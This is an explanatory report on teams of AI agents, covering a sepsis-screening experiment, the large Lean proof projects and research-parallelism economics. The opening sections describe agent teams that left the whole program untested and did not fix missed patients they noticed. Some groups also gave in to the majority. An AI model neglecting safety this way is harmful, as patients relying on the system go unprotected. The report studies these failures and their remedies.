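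The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and sending one home cost $500. Of the 100 patients in the test, 28 had sepsis. Meeting the 95% goal meant treating at least 27 of them, which would cost an average of $1,445 per patient even if nobody else was treated, so the agents had to decide which goal to give up.

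Teams' programs caught fewer cases, by 59 percentage points with Mythos Preview, about 35 with Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and 5 or less with two other models. A low score doesn't necessarily mean bad programming, because a program that catches fewer cases generally treats fewer patients, which keeps the cost of care down. But judging by the records, many teams probably didn't choose this outcome knowingly, because nobody had tested the finished program on real data.

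Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on why bystanders often don't help in an emergency when others are present. Agents in teams were less likely than single agents to test the whole program, to notice that it missed patients, or to fix the problem once they noticed it. They tended to keep to their own part, like the executives in Simon and Dearborn's study who saw a company's problems in terms of their own departments.

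Across all the models, single agents' programs caught 24 percentage points more cases than teams' programs. Among runs that were alike in whether any agent tested the program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it, the difference was 4 points, so these three behaviors account for about 84% of the gap. This is good evidence but not proof, because the researchers didn't control the behaviors directly and relied on another AI model to identify them in the records. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the behaviors explained much less of the gap.

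Several obvious remedies did not work reliably:

- giving all nine agents a group chat
- having agents review each other's work, even with instructions to look for safety problems
- telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for the safety of the whole system.

Making one programmer the safety lead, with permission to change any file, worked much better. The most reliable remedy also had the project manager write a document setting out the safety requirements before dividing the work. With both measures, teams' sepsis programs caught about as many cases as single agents' programs, even in the worst runs. On the news task, the combination closed most of the gap for every model except Opus 4.6, whose teams remained 8 points behind.

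The document alone made agents somewhat more cautious but no more likely to test the whole program. Giving one agent both the duty and the authority to fix problems seems to have led to more of that testing. This takes some of that agent's time, but not every agent has to keep track of the whole project.

### Do stronger models lose less in teams?

Stronger models seem to be better at pooling what they know. Anthropic tested this by giving groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts shared by all four agents favored the wrong option, but each agent also had facts of its own that, combined with the others', favored the right one. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly almost every time. Groups using Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, but groups using other models did so only 17 to 36% of the time, which is worse than tossing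 a coin. The weaker models could all solve the problem alone when they had all the facts, so their groups failed because agents did not mention their own facts or gave in to the majority.

This doesn't carry over to diffusion of responsibility. In the sepsis task, the gap between single agents and teams was largest for Mythos Preview, the most capable model Srinivasan and colleagues tested. In the news task, its gap was the smallest, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the other models. A company therefore can't predict how safely a team of copies of a model will handle a task from the model's ability or its results on another task.

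Stronger models also give more similar answers. On the hard multiple-choice questions, Bertalanič and Fortuna estimated that debating teams could never count as more than 1.18 agents with a small version of Qwen2.5, and 1.04 with a version over four times as large. This is partly because stronger models are right more often, and thirty agents that all give the correct answer count as one. Such agreement is harmless when the answer is correct, but it also means that adding copies of a strong model does little to catch the mistakes it still makes.

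Kim and colleagues repeated their web search test with three newer models. The best of four teams raised the success rate from 45% to 48% for GPT-5.2, from 36% to 50% for Gemini 3.0 Pro and from 34% to 48% for Gemini 3.0 Flash. Picking the best team after seeing the results exaggerates these gains, but the results give no sign that teams become useless as models improve. The researchers' statistical model picked the hybrid team every time, though a centralized or decentralized team always did better.

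In all of these experiments, researchers organized the agents with prompts and software rather than training them as a team for the task. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) argues that this approach is unlikely to last. If developers succeed in training models for teamwork, later teams could waste less effort on conflicting changes and unshared facts than those tested here.

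## How did projects with hundreds or thousands of AI agents coordinate?

The largest teams in Anthropic's game-building test had 80 agents and worked for 12 hours. In the second half of 2026, AI companies ran bigger or longer mathematics projects and partly described how the agents worked together.

Anthropic formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem twice, with teams of very different sizes. Formalizing a proof means rewriting it in a language such as Lean so that a computer can check every step, including the ones a mathematician would skip as obvious. The theorem is that no positive integers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995, in 129 pages.

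### A graph of statements

In August 2026, dozens of copies of Claude wrote a complete formal proof in 11 days, using about 6 billion output tokens. Anthropic released it in September. The proof has 13 million lines of code and relies on about 29,500 intermediate theorems. One researcher, Tianyi Peng, occasionally told the agents what to prioritize.

Earlier attempts had failed. The agents made some progress but soon lost track of the state of the project and stopped collaborating effectively. DAPLab's *Prove2Me* (2026), a project page from Columbia University, adds that they duplicated work. Still, about 7% of the final proof, excluding boilerplate, came from these attempts.

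The agents succeeded after Anthropic moved them to Prove2Me, a platform that Peng's group at Columbia had built. It stores a graph that links each theorem to the smaller theorems its proof relies on. An agent that can't prove a theorem directly can propose smaller ones and prove that the theorem follows from them. Each smaller theorem becomes an open task for any agent, and once agents have proved them all, the platform marks the larger theorem as proved. An agent looking for work can therefore check the graph instead of asking other agents what they have finished.

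In *Prove2Me*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) describe a platform that keeps each theorem's statement separate from its proof. Nobody can edit a statement once it is on the platform, so agents can prove a theorem and use it elsewhere at the same time, because neither task depends on how the proof works. This is the kind of modularity Parnas recommended, with the statement as the part everyone has to agree on. They chose this design because agents who fill in the gaps of one large proof in shared files interfere with each other, and after each change the computer has to recheck everything that depends on it. Some earlier projects sent all changes through a single queue, which became the bottleneck.

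Agreeing on statements still takes work. If several agents state the same theorem in incompatible ways, they can't build on one another's proofs. So Prove2Me lets the person who starts a project approve one official version of each important step.

A false statement can also waste the time of everyone who tries to prove it. In the Fermat project, agents usually checked each other's statements before anyone worked on them. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, a timeline of the project, describes a false statement that one agent approved on the last day. Before anyone had written a proof that used the statement, another agent calculated a case that the first agent had only reasoned about and found a counterexample.

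The graph also didn't contain everything the agents needed to know about each other's work, so they still needed some conversation to use what each of them knew. On the tenth day, one agent handed another a step that they expected to take weeks. It took two hours and sixteen minutes, mostly because the second agent had already written a proof that contained the hard part in a different form.

### A thousand agents and a database

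*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes how Anthropic repeated the job with 1,000 agents, without Prove2Me or a researcher directing them. The agents finished in 28.7 hours, used a third as many output tokens as the earlier run, and wrote a proof one-seventh as long.

Anthropic made one agent the lead and the other 999 its helpers. The lead was to split up the problem and assign the parts, and the helpers were to ask it about anything unclear. This is a very large span of control. Spending one minute on each helper would have taken the lead nearly 17 of the 28.7 hours.

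The agents also had a shared database, where they claimed tasks, left notes and logged finished work. Connecting every pair among a thousand agents would take 499,500 connections, but with a database each agent needs only one. If two agents try to claim the same task at once, the database can assign it to one and show the other that it is taken. Agents can also look up a note later if they need it, whereas a message reaches only the agents its sender thought of.

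Each agent wrote its proofs in a separate copy of the code, then submitted them to the main copy, where a program checked them. Automatic checking saves a lot of attention, because an agent that needs another agent's theorem only has to read the statement, which may be a few lines long. It doesn't have to read the proof or judge how careful the other agent was. Human code reviewers have no automatic proof that the code is correct, so they have to read the code itself.

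Hardware also limited how many agents could work together. Anthropic's single shared machine reached its limits at about 100 agents, and Anthropic had to stop or restart more than half of its 100-agent runs because memory, disk space or processing power ran out. It solved this by giving each agent its own virtual machine. Sharing a machine can slow a team down even if the agents never exchange a message, but a company can remove this limit by paying for more computers, which isn't true of most coordination overhead.

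### Did the larger team make the work faster?

The team of 1,000 finished about nine times as fast as the team of dozens. In the table, "dozens" means 24 to 96 agents, and the figures are calculated as if every agent ran the whole time.

| | Dozens of agents | 1,000 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 11 days | 28.7 hours |
| Agent-hours | 6,300 to 25,300 | 28,700 |
| Output tokens | About 6 billion | About 2 billion |
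| Output tokens per hour, whole team | 23 million | 70 million |
| Lines of code | 13 million | About 1.9 million |

The extra agents were only part of the reason for the speed. The larger team also ran on a newer model, and Anthropic gave it a list of 60 statements to prove, consisting of the final theorem and 59 steps toward it. It also received the definitions those statements use, a one-sentence sketch of the route, and 47 theorems that the earlier team had proved. The earlier team had to work out most of this itself, although it could build on existing libraries of formal mathematics. However, the larger team had no researcher or specialized platform to help it.

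The token counts roughly show where the speed came from. The larger team needed only a third as many tokens, which by itself would make the job three times as fast. It also wrote about three times as many tokens per hour, which accounts for the rest. Yet it had 10 to 42 times as many agents, so each wrote far fewer tokens per hour than an agent in the smaller team. They may have spent much of their time waiting for Lean to check their work, for another agent's theorem, or for a task. Some of the difference could also come from the model or the hardware.

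Despite its head start, the larger team used more agent-hours than the smaller one. That would be a serious drawback if the agents were people on hourly wages. But a company that pays mainly for tokens loses little when an agent waits, and the larger team used far fewer tokens. A team of copies can therefore be cheap and fast even if it is inefficient per agent.

Chen and colleagues also compare a small team with a large one. Six agents on the Prove2Me platform formalized a textbook in 13 days, writing 151,000 lines of code. An earlier project used 30,000 agent runs to formalize a different textbook in a week, with 130,000 lines. The small team's work cost about $400 in subscriptions, and the large project's an estimated $100,000 at metered prices. Chen and colleagues warn that the books differed in difficulty and that the costs are not comparable. The small team also had newer models, so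 they can't separate the effect of the models from that of the platform. Still, the example shows that very few agents can be enough if an extra week is acceptable.

### Searching for a proof with 10,000 agents

Agents formalizing a proof have a published version to follow, but OpenAI used a much larger team to look for a proof that nobody had. Mathematicians had long wanted to know whether a smooth flow governed by the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can reach infinite speed in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that about 10,000 agents proved that it can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. They finished about 88 hours after OpenAI launched the first agents. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that the effort cost millions of dollars.

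OpenAI divided the agents into groups by approach. Some groups tried to prove that the flow always stays smooth, while others tried to prove that it can break down. Agents could communicate within their own group. Later, OpenAI used its coding tool Codex to condense the most useful ideas from every group into new instructions, and the group that solved the problem received such instructions. The condensed instructions were the kind of filter Simon recommended.

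While solving the problem, the agents sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion output tokens. If the 10,000 agents produced all of this and ran the whole time, each sent about three messages an hour on average, or one for every 48,000 tokens it wrote. If every message had gone to all the other agents, each would have received about 2.7 million, far too many to read. The agents must have communicated selectively, but OpenAI does not explain how they chose whom to write to or how they divided the work.

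It is also unclear how much the team's size mattered. Nearly 100 agents had already solved a related problem, about a fluid without viscosity, in roughly 50 hours. OpenAI gave their solution to the agents working on Navier–Stokes and switched those agents to a further trained version of the model during the project. Quanta Magazine reports that the result also relied heavily on a strategy developed by the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Credit is disputed because OpenAI started the project after hearing a rumor about work by Tristan Buckmaster and Anthropic's Levent Alpöge. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw that work before its release.

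Automatic checking played a different role here than in the Fermat projects. The agents found the argument first, and the model GPT-6 Astra then took another 17 hours to formalize and check it in Lean. When many agents try different approaches to the same problem, most attempts can fail as long as someone can recognize the one that works.

### A plan that mathematicians had already made

Axiom Math, a startup, used a much smaller team to formalize a much longer proof, that of the classification of finite simple groups. The classification lists all the basic building blocks of finite groups, which mathematicians use to describe symmetry. Its proof runs to about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the company's engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of agents for 24 days, and the project produced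 about 43.1 million lines of Lean.

The agents started from a plan. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues show the original blueprint in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*. It maps statements from the published literature and has 108 milestones. Huxiu's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), a Chinese news report, adds that Axiom's system split the proof into about 380 tasks. These averaged more than 110,000 lines of code each, so an agent could probably do a lot of work on one before it needed anything from the others.

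The original mathematicians had already done much of the work of dividing the problem, having spent decades breaking it into theorems that others could cite. But their published work contained mistakes, and Axiom found 34 noteworthy places where its proof had to depart from it. The most serious mistake was in the argument for the Unbalanced Group Theorem, where the formal proof had to use a different argument. Lean accepts the final theorem only when every gap has been filled, including the kind that mathematicians can miss for years while building on a colleague's theorem.

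### How much other work is like this?

All four projects were about proofs, which suit large teams unusually well. People or agents can state each part of a formal proof precisely before anyone works on it, and a computer can check each part with little computation. Correct parts also guarantee a correct whole, so nobody has to test whether they work together. If Lean accepts the proofs of three small theorems, and a proof that a larger theorem follows from them, then the larger theorem is true.

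Most products lack that last guarantee. Programmers can write automatic tests for each part of a program, but the parts can pass and still make a bad product, like the games from Anthropic's test whose controls baffled players. Searching for security bugs is closer to mathematics, because finding each bug is useful on its own and an agent can often show that the bug is real. Making a program run faster also suits a team of agents if good tests already exist, though two improvements may not work together. A policy report is easy to divide into chapters, but no program can check whether its advice is sound or its chapters agree.

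Even in mathematics, a computer can't check everything that matters. Lean confirms that a proof establishes a statement, but not that the statement means what its author intended. Chen and colleagues cite an audit in which only about 43% of the proved statements were faithful to the original mathematics. Their remedy is to have people check the goal, the definitions and the main steps, and leave the rest to agents. This works well for Fermat's Last Theorem, because the goal fits on one line.

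The finished proof may also be hard to use. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who leads a separate project to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem, confirmed that Anthropic's August proof is correct. In his blog post Xena's *FLT* (2026), he reports that a computer takes nearly 20 times as long to process the proof as Lean's entire mathematics library. Buzzard still plans to add basic definitions to that library and write a guide to help people explore the modern proof. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) favor large-scale formalization but warn that doing it badly would probably cause lasting damage.

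Companies can make more of their work suitable for large teams by writing precise requirements and tests in advance. But this takes time from people who understand the whole job, and adding agents doesn't shorten this step.

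## How much faster does research go when AI workers are added in parallel?

AI companies want teams of agents to check proofs and also to do research, including on AI itself. The speedup from adding agents would depend on the scaling exponent λ, which economists were estimating for human researchers long before teams of AI agents existed.

### Two reasons why research slows down

The usual starting point is an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, write it as

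growth rate of *A* = θ*A*^(−β)*I*^λ

Here *A* is the level of technology, *I* is the amount of research going on, and θ (theta) is a constant. λ describes how much adding researchers speeds up progress at a given moment. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers make progress only twice as fast. Economists call this shortfall the "stepping on toes" effect, because people who do research at the same time duplicate each other's work or get in each other's way.

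β describes a different problem, which is that ideas get harder to find as technology advances. If β is 0.5 and technology becomes four times as advanced, the same researchers make progress half as fast.

The two effects are hard to tell apart in historical data. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses a λ of 0.75 and a β of 2.4 for the whole economy. When the number of researchers grows steadily, technology eventually grows at λ/β times that rate, so 4% more researchers a year give 1.25% growth in technology. But a λ of 0.375 and a β of 1.2 would give the same growth. The two pairs give different results only when the number of researchers changes abruptly. If it rose tenfold overnight, progress would immediately go 5.6 times as fast with the first pair and 2.4 times as fast with the second. AI could cause such a jump, and we can learn little about its effect from a history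 of steady growth.

Estimates of λ for people vary widely. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) lists earlier studies, most of which put it between 0.1 and 0.5, though one set of estimates for rich countries reaches 0.85. Doubling the number of researchers would speed up progress by 7% if λ is 0.1 and by 80% if it is 0.85. Erdil and colleagues cite a 2020 meta-analysis by Sequeira and Neves that found fairly strong diminishing returns.

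These estimates are weak because researchers have trouble measuring both research effort and its results. Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues, for example, wanted to study the falling price of light but gave up because they could not count all the relevant research, which ranged from electric generators to LEDs. Studies that count patents can go wrong when patent law changes. Erdil and colleagues report that often no measure of research effort fits the data significantly better than assuming that λ is 0, meaning that adding researchers makes no difference. That is implausible, so the data are evidently too poor to show what λ is.

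### Why λ matters for AI progress

An intelligence explosion is AI progress that speeds itself up. Suppose AI does all AI research, and better software lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers. The extra researchers multiply the speed of progress by 2^λ, but the next ideas are harder to find, which divides it by 2^β. Each doubling therefore speeds up progress if λ is larger than β, and slows it down if λ is smaller, even though the number of researchers keeps growing.

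A small difference in λ can therefore determine whether progress speeds up or slows down. Suppose β is 0.5 (an invented figure). With a λ of 0.6, each doubling speeds up progress by 7%, and after ten doublings progress is twice as fast as at the start. With a λ of 0.4, progress after ten doublings is half as fast as at the start.

Forecasters usually look at history to decide which case applies. If software has improved faster than the number of people and computers working on it has grown, λ is probably larger than β. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) describes this reasoning and its limits. The historical figures mostly reflect human researchers, and λ could be lower or higher for AI agents. It could be higher, for instance, because a company that adds copies of a good model doesn't have to settle for weaker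 recruits.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) compares the growing number of AI researchers to population growth. In its model, smarter AI alone cannot keep growth exponential. Software also has to become more efficient, so that the same computers can run more researchers. Either way, progress slows if people have to do some of the work, because they become the bottleneck.

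Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) used a model of this kind in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* to simulate an economy in which AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors. In their model, better technology speeds up research, and a larger economy funds more of it. Growth in the simulation became explosive within six years.

### What λ might be for agent teams

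Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, estimated λ for AI agents in his 2026 post "Swarm Scaling". Clark (2026) quotes its main results in *Import AI 475*. A team of four agents needed about twice as many tokens in total as a single agent to do equally well. Each of the four therefore wrote about half as many tokens as the single agent, and since they worked at the same time, they could in theory finish in about half the time.

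If four times as many workers do a job twice as fast, λ is 0.5. Overall, Ord estimates that using ten times as many agents is equivalent to using 3 to 5 times as many tokens in one agent, which puts λ between about 0.48 and 0.70. That is toward the upper end of the range economists have found for people.

The table shows what different values would mean for a team that grows a thousandfold, if λ stayed the same at every size.

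| λ | Speedup from 1,000 times the workers | Total tokens for the same job |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 8 times | 126 times as many |
| 0.5 | 32 times | 32 times as many |
| 0.7 | 126 times | 8 times as many |

At a λ of 0.5, a job that takes one agent 32 days would take 1,000 agents one day. They would use about 32 times as many tokens, because 1,000 agents would each work for a thirty-second of the time. A company in a hurry might pay for the extra tokens, but a company with a fixed budget and no deadline would do better to use one agent.

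Ord's range implies a speedup of 27 to 125 times for a thousandfold increase in agents, depending on whether ten times the agents are worth 3 or 5 times the tokens. The extrapolation also assumes that λ does not fall as teams grow, which a comparison between one agent and four cannot show.

In a July 2026 interview with the podcaster Rob Wiblin, Ord said that AI improving itself probably would not cause an intelligence explosion. In the later post he wrote that he had hoped λ for agents would be low enough to make an explosion less likely, but that this "appears to not be the case". His estimate removes one reason to expect that extra agents would add little. It does not show that λ is larger than β, because that also depends on how quickly ideas in AI research get harder to find.

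An earlier experiment also found that running agents in parallel saves time but costs more. *AgentRxiv* (2025) describes automated laboratories that write research papers and build on each other's results. Three laboratories working at the same time wrote 40 papers each and reached accuracy milestones sooner than a single laboratory. But together they cost $279.60, compared with $92.00 for the single laboratory, and some of the extra work was redundant. The agents used models that are now old, and current agents may be better at avoiding duplicate work.

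### Faster, or able to solve harder problems?

Ramez Naam, a writer on technology, argues in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026) that adding agents can solve many problems faster but does much less to increase the difficulty of the problems AI can solve. In the experiments Naam collected, gains on harder problems shrank very quickly as teams grew and sometimes seemed to stop. When Naam extended the trends to a billion agents, the gains were orders of magnitude smaller than forecasts of an intelligence explosion assume.

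This does not necessarily contradict Ord, because the two measure different things. Suppose one agent's score on a hard test rises by 6 points with every tenfold increase in tokens (an invented figure). At a λ of 0.5, a thousand agents are worth about 32 times as many tokens, which raises the score by only 9 points. If one agent can already do a job, however, the same thousand agents would finish it about 32 times as fast. Scores on hard tests can therefore level off even if λ is fairly high.

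Which measure matters for AI progress depends on what holds research back. If AI research mostly consists of many experiments that current models can design and run, a large speedup would be very valuable. If it needs ideas that current models rarely produce, even a million copies may not help much. Naam thinks an intelligence explosion might need conceptual breakthroughs, and says the harder question is whether teams of agents can produce them. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof doesn't settle that question, because a smaller team with more time might also have found it.

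Naam also cites OpenAI figures showing that token use per researcher grew 124-fold while experiments per researcher grew only 1.6-fold. If only token use had changed, that would imply an exponent of about 0.1. But experiments also need computing power, which OpenAI may not have increased nearly as much, and researchers may have used AI to improve each experiment instead of running more of them. The figures are a good reason not to treat token use as a measure of progress, but they are weak evidence of how well agents work together.

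In an earlier essay, Naam tentatively estimated that the feedback from AI software to AI research is five to ten times too weak to sustain itself. Naam also admits having less experimental data than the argument needs, and treats newly released data from Anthropic as a natural experiment that could test the essay's conclusions.

Noah Smith, an economics blogger who republished Naam's essay, wrote in the introduction that he wasn't sure how much the limits of agent teams matter while models keep improving so quickly. Smith (2026) later summarized the wider debate in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* Luis Garicano, whose model of knowledge hierarchies explains how many workers a manager can support, and Alex Imas argue that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. They find that AI progress has sped up but that each further improvement requires more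 resources. Their argument concerns β and would hold even if agents worked together perfectly.

On the other side, the AI evaluator METR studied research at Anthropic and guessed that AI was responsible for most of the current speedup in progress, perhaps 80%. Smith cautions that the report relies on unpublished data and on Anthropic's own measure of AI capability. Even if the figure is right, it combines everything AI does for Anthropic, so one very good assistant for each researcher could produce the same figure as a large team of AI workers.

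Dwarkesh Patel, who imagined firms run by copies of one AI, expects AI to progress in AI research as it did in mathematics, where it went in a few years from making mistakes in simple addition to solving a Millennium Prize problem. He argues that in both fields an AI can check its answers, practice thousands of times, and make progress by persisting and borrowing ideas from neighboring fields. If he is right, AI research has plenty of work that many agents can do at once. But checking an idea in AI research often means training a model, which takes more time and computing power than checking a proof.

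### When experiments build on each other

Improvements in AI research also tend to build on earlier ones. In *Predictable Swarm Scaling* (2026), AI researcher Wenhao Chai simulated how this affects teams of agents. He represented a task as a network of steps, where each step can start only once the steps it builds on are finished. He based the shape of the networks on two experiments in which AI searched for better ways to train a language model and an image generator.

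A typical network has about 723 steps in 17 layers. A step takes 1 unit of time in the first layer, 10 in the last, and somewhere in between in the other layers. One agent would need roughly 3,000 units to finish everything. But every step after the first layer builds on at least one step in the layer before it, so a chain through all 17 layers takes about 94 units however many agents are available.

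No team could therefore finish such a network more than about 30 times as fast as one agent, even if its members never had to exchange a message. Amdahl's law describes the same kind of limit. The exponent λ could be at most about 0.5 between one agent and 1,000, and would have to be below 0.4 between one agent and 10,000. A team of four, however, could find enough separate steps to reach a much higher exponent. An exponent measured on a small team may therefore be far too high for a large one.

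Chai scores the agents on coverage, the share of steps they finish, and on best score, the highest value among the finished steps, such as the quality of the best training method so far. In the early layers, about five in six changes improve on the method they started from, compared with one in three in the last layer. The best method usually comes near the end of a long chain, 94% of the way down in the real language-model experiment. A large team can thus raise coverage quickly by trying many variations, but raising the best score takes a series of improvements. That would produce the pattern Naam describes, in which more agents finish more work but add less to the best result.

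The simulation could exaggerate how long agents have to wait. The real networks show which earlier method each new method started from, but some later changes might have worked just as well on an earlier method, in which case agents could have tested them at the same time. Two experiments are also too few to show what most AI research is like.

### Improving the ability to use more researchers

Under Jones's equation, at any fixed λ above 0, a company could make progress as fast as it liked by adding enough researchers. Trammell, head of economics at the research organization Epoch AI, considers this implausible. He gives the example of doubling a robot factory's productivity. Today's engineers won't manage it in ten minutes, however many join, because they have to find improvements, make them, test them, and probably repeat the process several times.

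He proposes that research also needs "parallelization technology", meaning whatever lets people or agents divide work, do it at the same time and combine the results. An accurate simulator of the factory would count, because engineers could use it to test many changes at once. So would software that coordinates a team of agents. The amount of useful research at any moment depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the technology that lets them work in parallel.

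Suppose a company has 1,000 AI researchers and can make good use of up to 10,000. The number of researchers doubles every three months, but the ceiling on how many it can use doubles only once a year. The company stays below the ceiling for about 13 months, so an experiment in the first year would not detect it. After two years, the company has 256,000 researchers and can use only 40,000 of them. If λ is 0.5 as long as the company is below the ceiling, progress is then about 6 times as fast as at the start, instead of the 16 times it would be without a ceiling.

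Trammell describes three possible outcomes once AI has taken over research:

- If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as the supply of researchers grows, the ceiling doesn't matter and the usual forecasts hold.
- If it improves more slowly than that, but still faster than technology in general, an intelligence explosion happens more slowly.
- If it improves only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, AI may raise the growth rate once without making it climb indefinitely.

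A less abrupt version of the idea is that λ falls as the number of researchers grows. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, which credits Trammell with this point, suggests that a fast-growing population of AI researchers might first do the work that is easiest to divide. Adding more researchers would then speed up the remaining work less.

Trammell expects AI to be much better than people at using large numbers of researchers, partly because new copies need no training. But he treats this as a single large improvement. If the number of agents grows faster, it could still reach the new limit on how many can work together effectively, and raising that limit again is also a research problem. Some training runs would also take as long as before, because each stage of the computation has to wait for the previous one. Faster chips shorten that wait, but adding more chips often doesn't.

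The technology for coordinating agents is improving. In *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, Lin (2026) compared how older and newer teams of agents at Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, built a version of the database program SQLite from scratch. With better coordination, the newer teams produced work of similar quality at a fraction of the cost. This is one company's test of its own system, and lower cost doesn't necessarily mean that Cursor could now use more agents at once. To find out how fast the limit on useful team size is rising, somebody would have to measure the largest useful team before and after each improvement in coordination.

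Trammell suggests doing this with a well-defined problem, such as making the small language model NanoGPT train more efficiently. Researchers would give the problem to larger and larger groups of agents for a fixed period, and find the point at which additional agents mostly duplicate work or add coordination overhead. They could then repeat the test with better coordination software. The experiment would have to distinguish between losses from working in parallel and losses that arise because each further improvement is harder to find. Economists have the same difficulty separating λ from β.

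AI could also speed up research without larger teams, for example by getting better at judging which experiments are worth running. Trammell thinks copies of an AI model could eventually become more useful to each other too. Today they tend to share the same biases, and he suggests a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr. But he expects teams of AI researchers to become more varied than human teams in time, because retraining a model is far easier than changing a person's mind.
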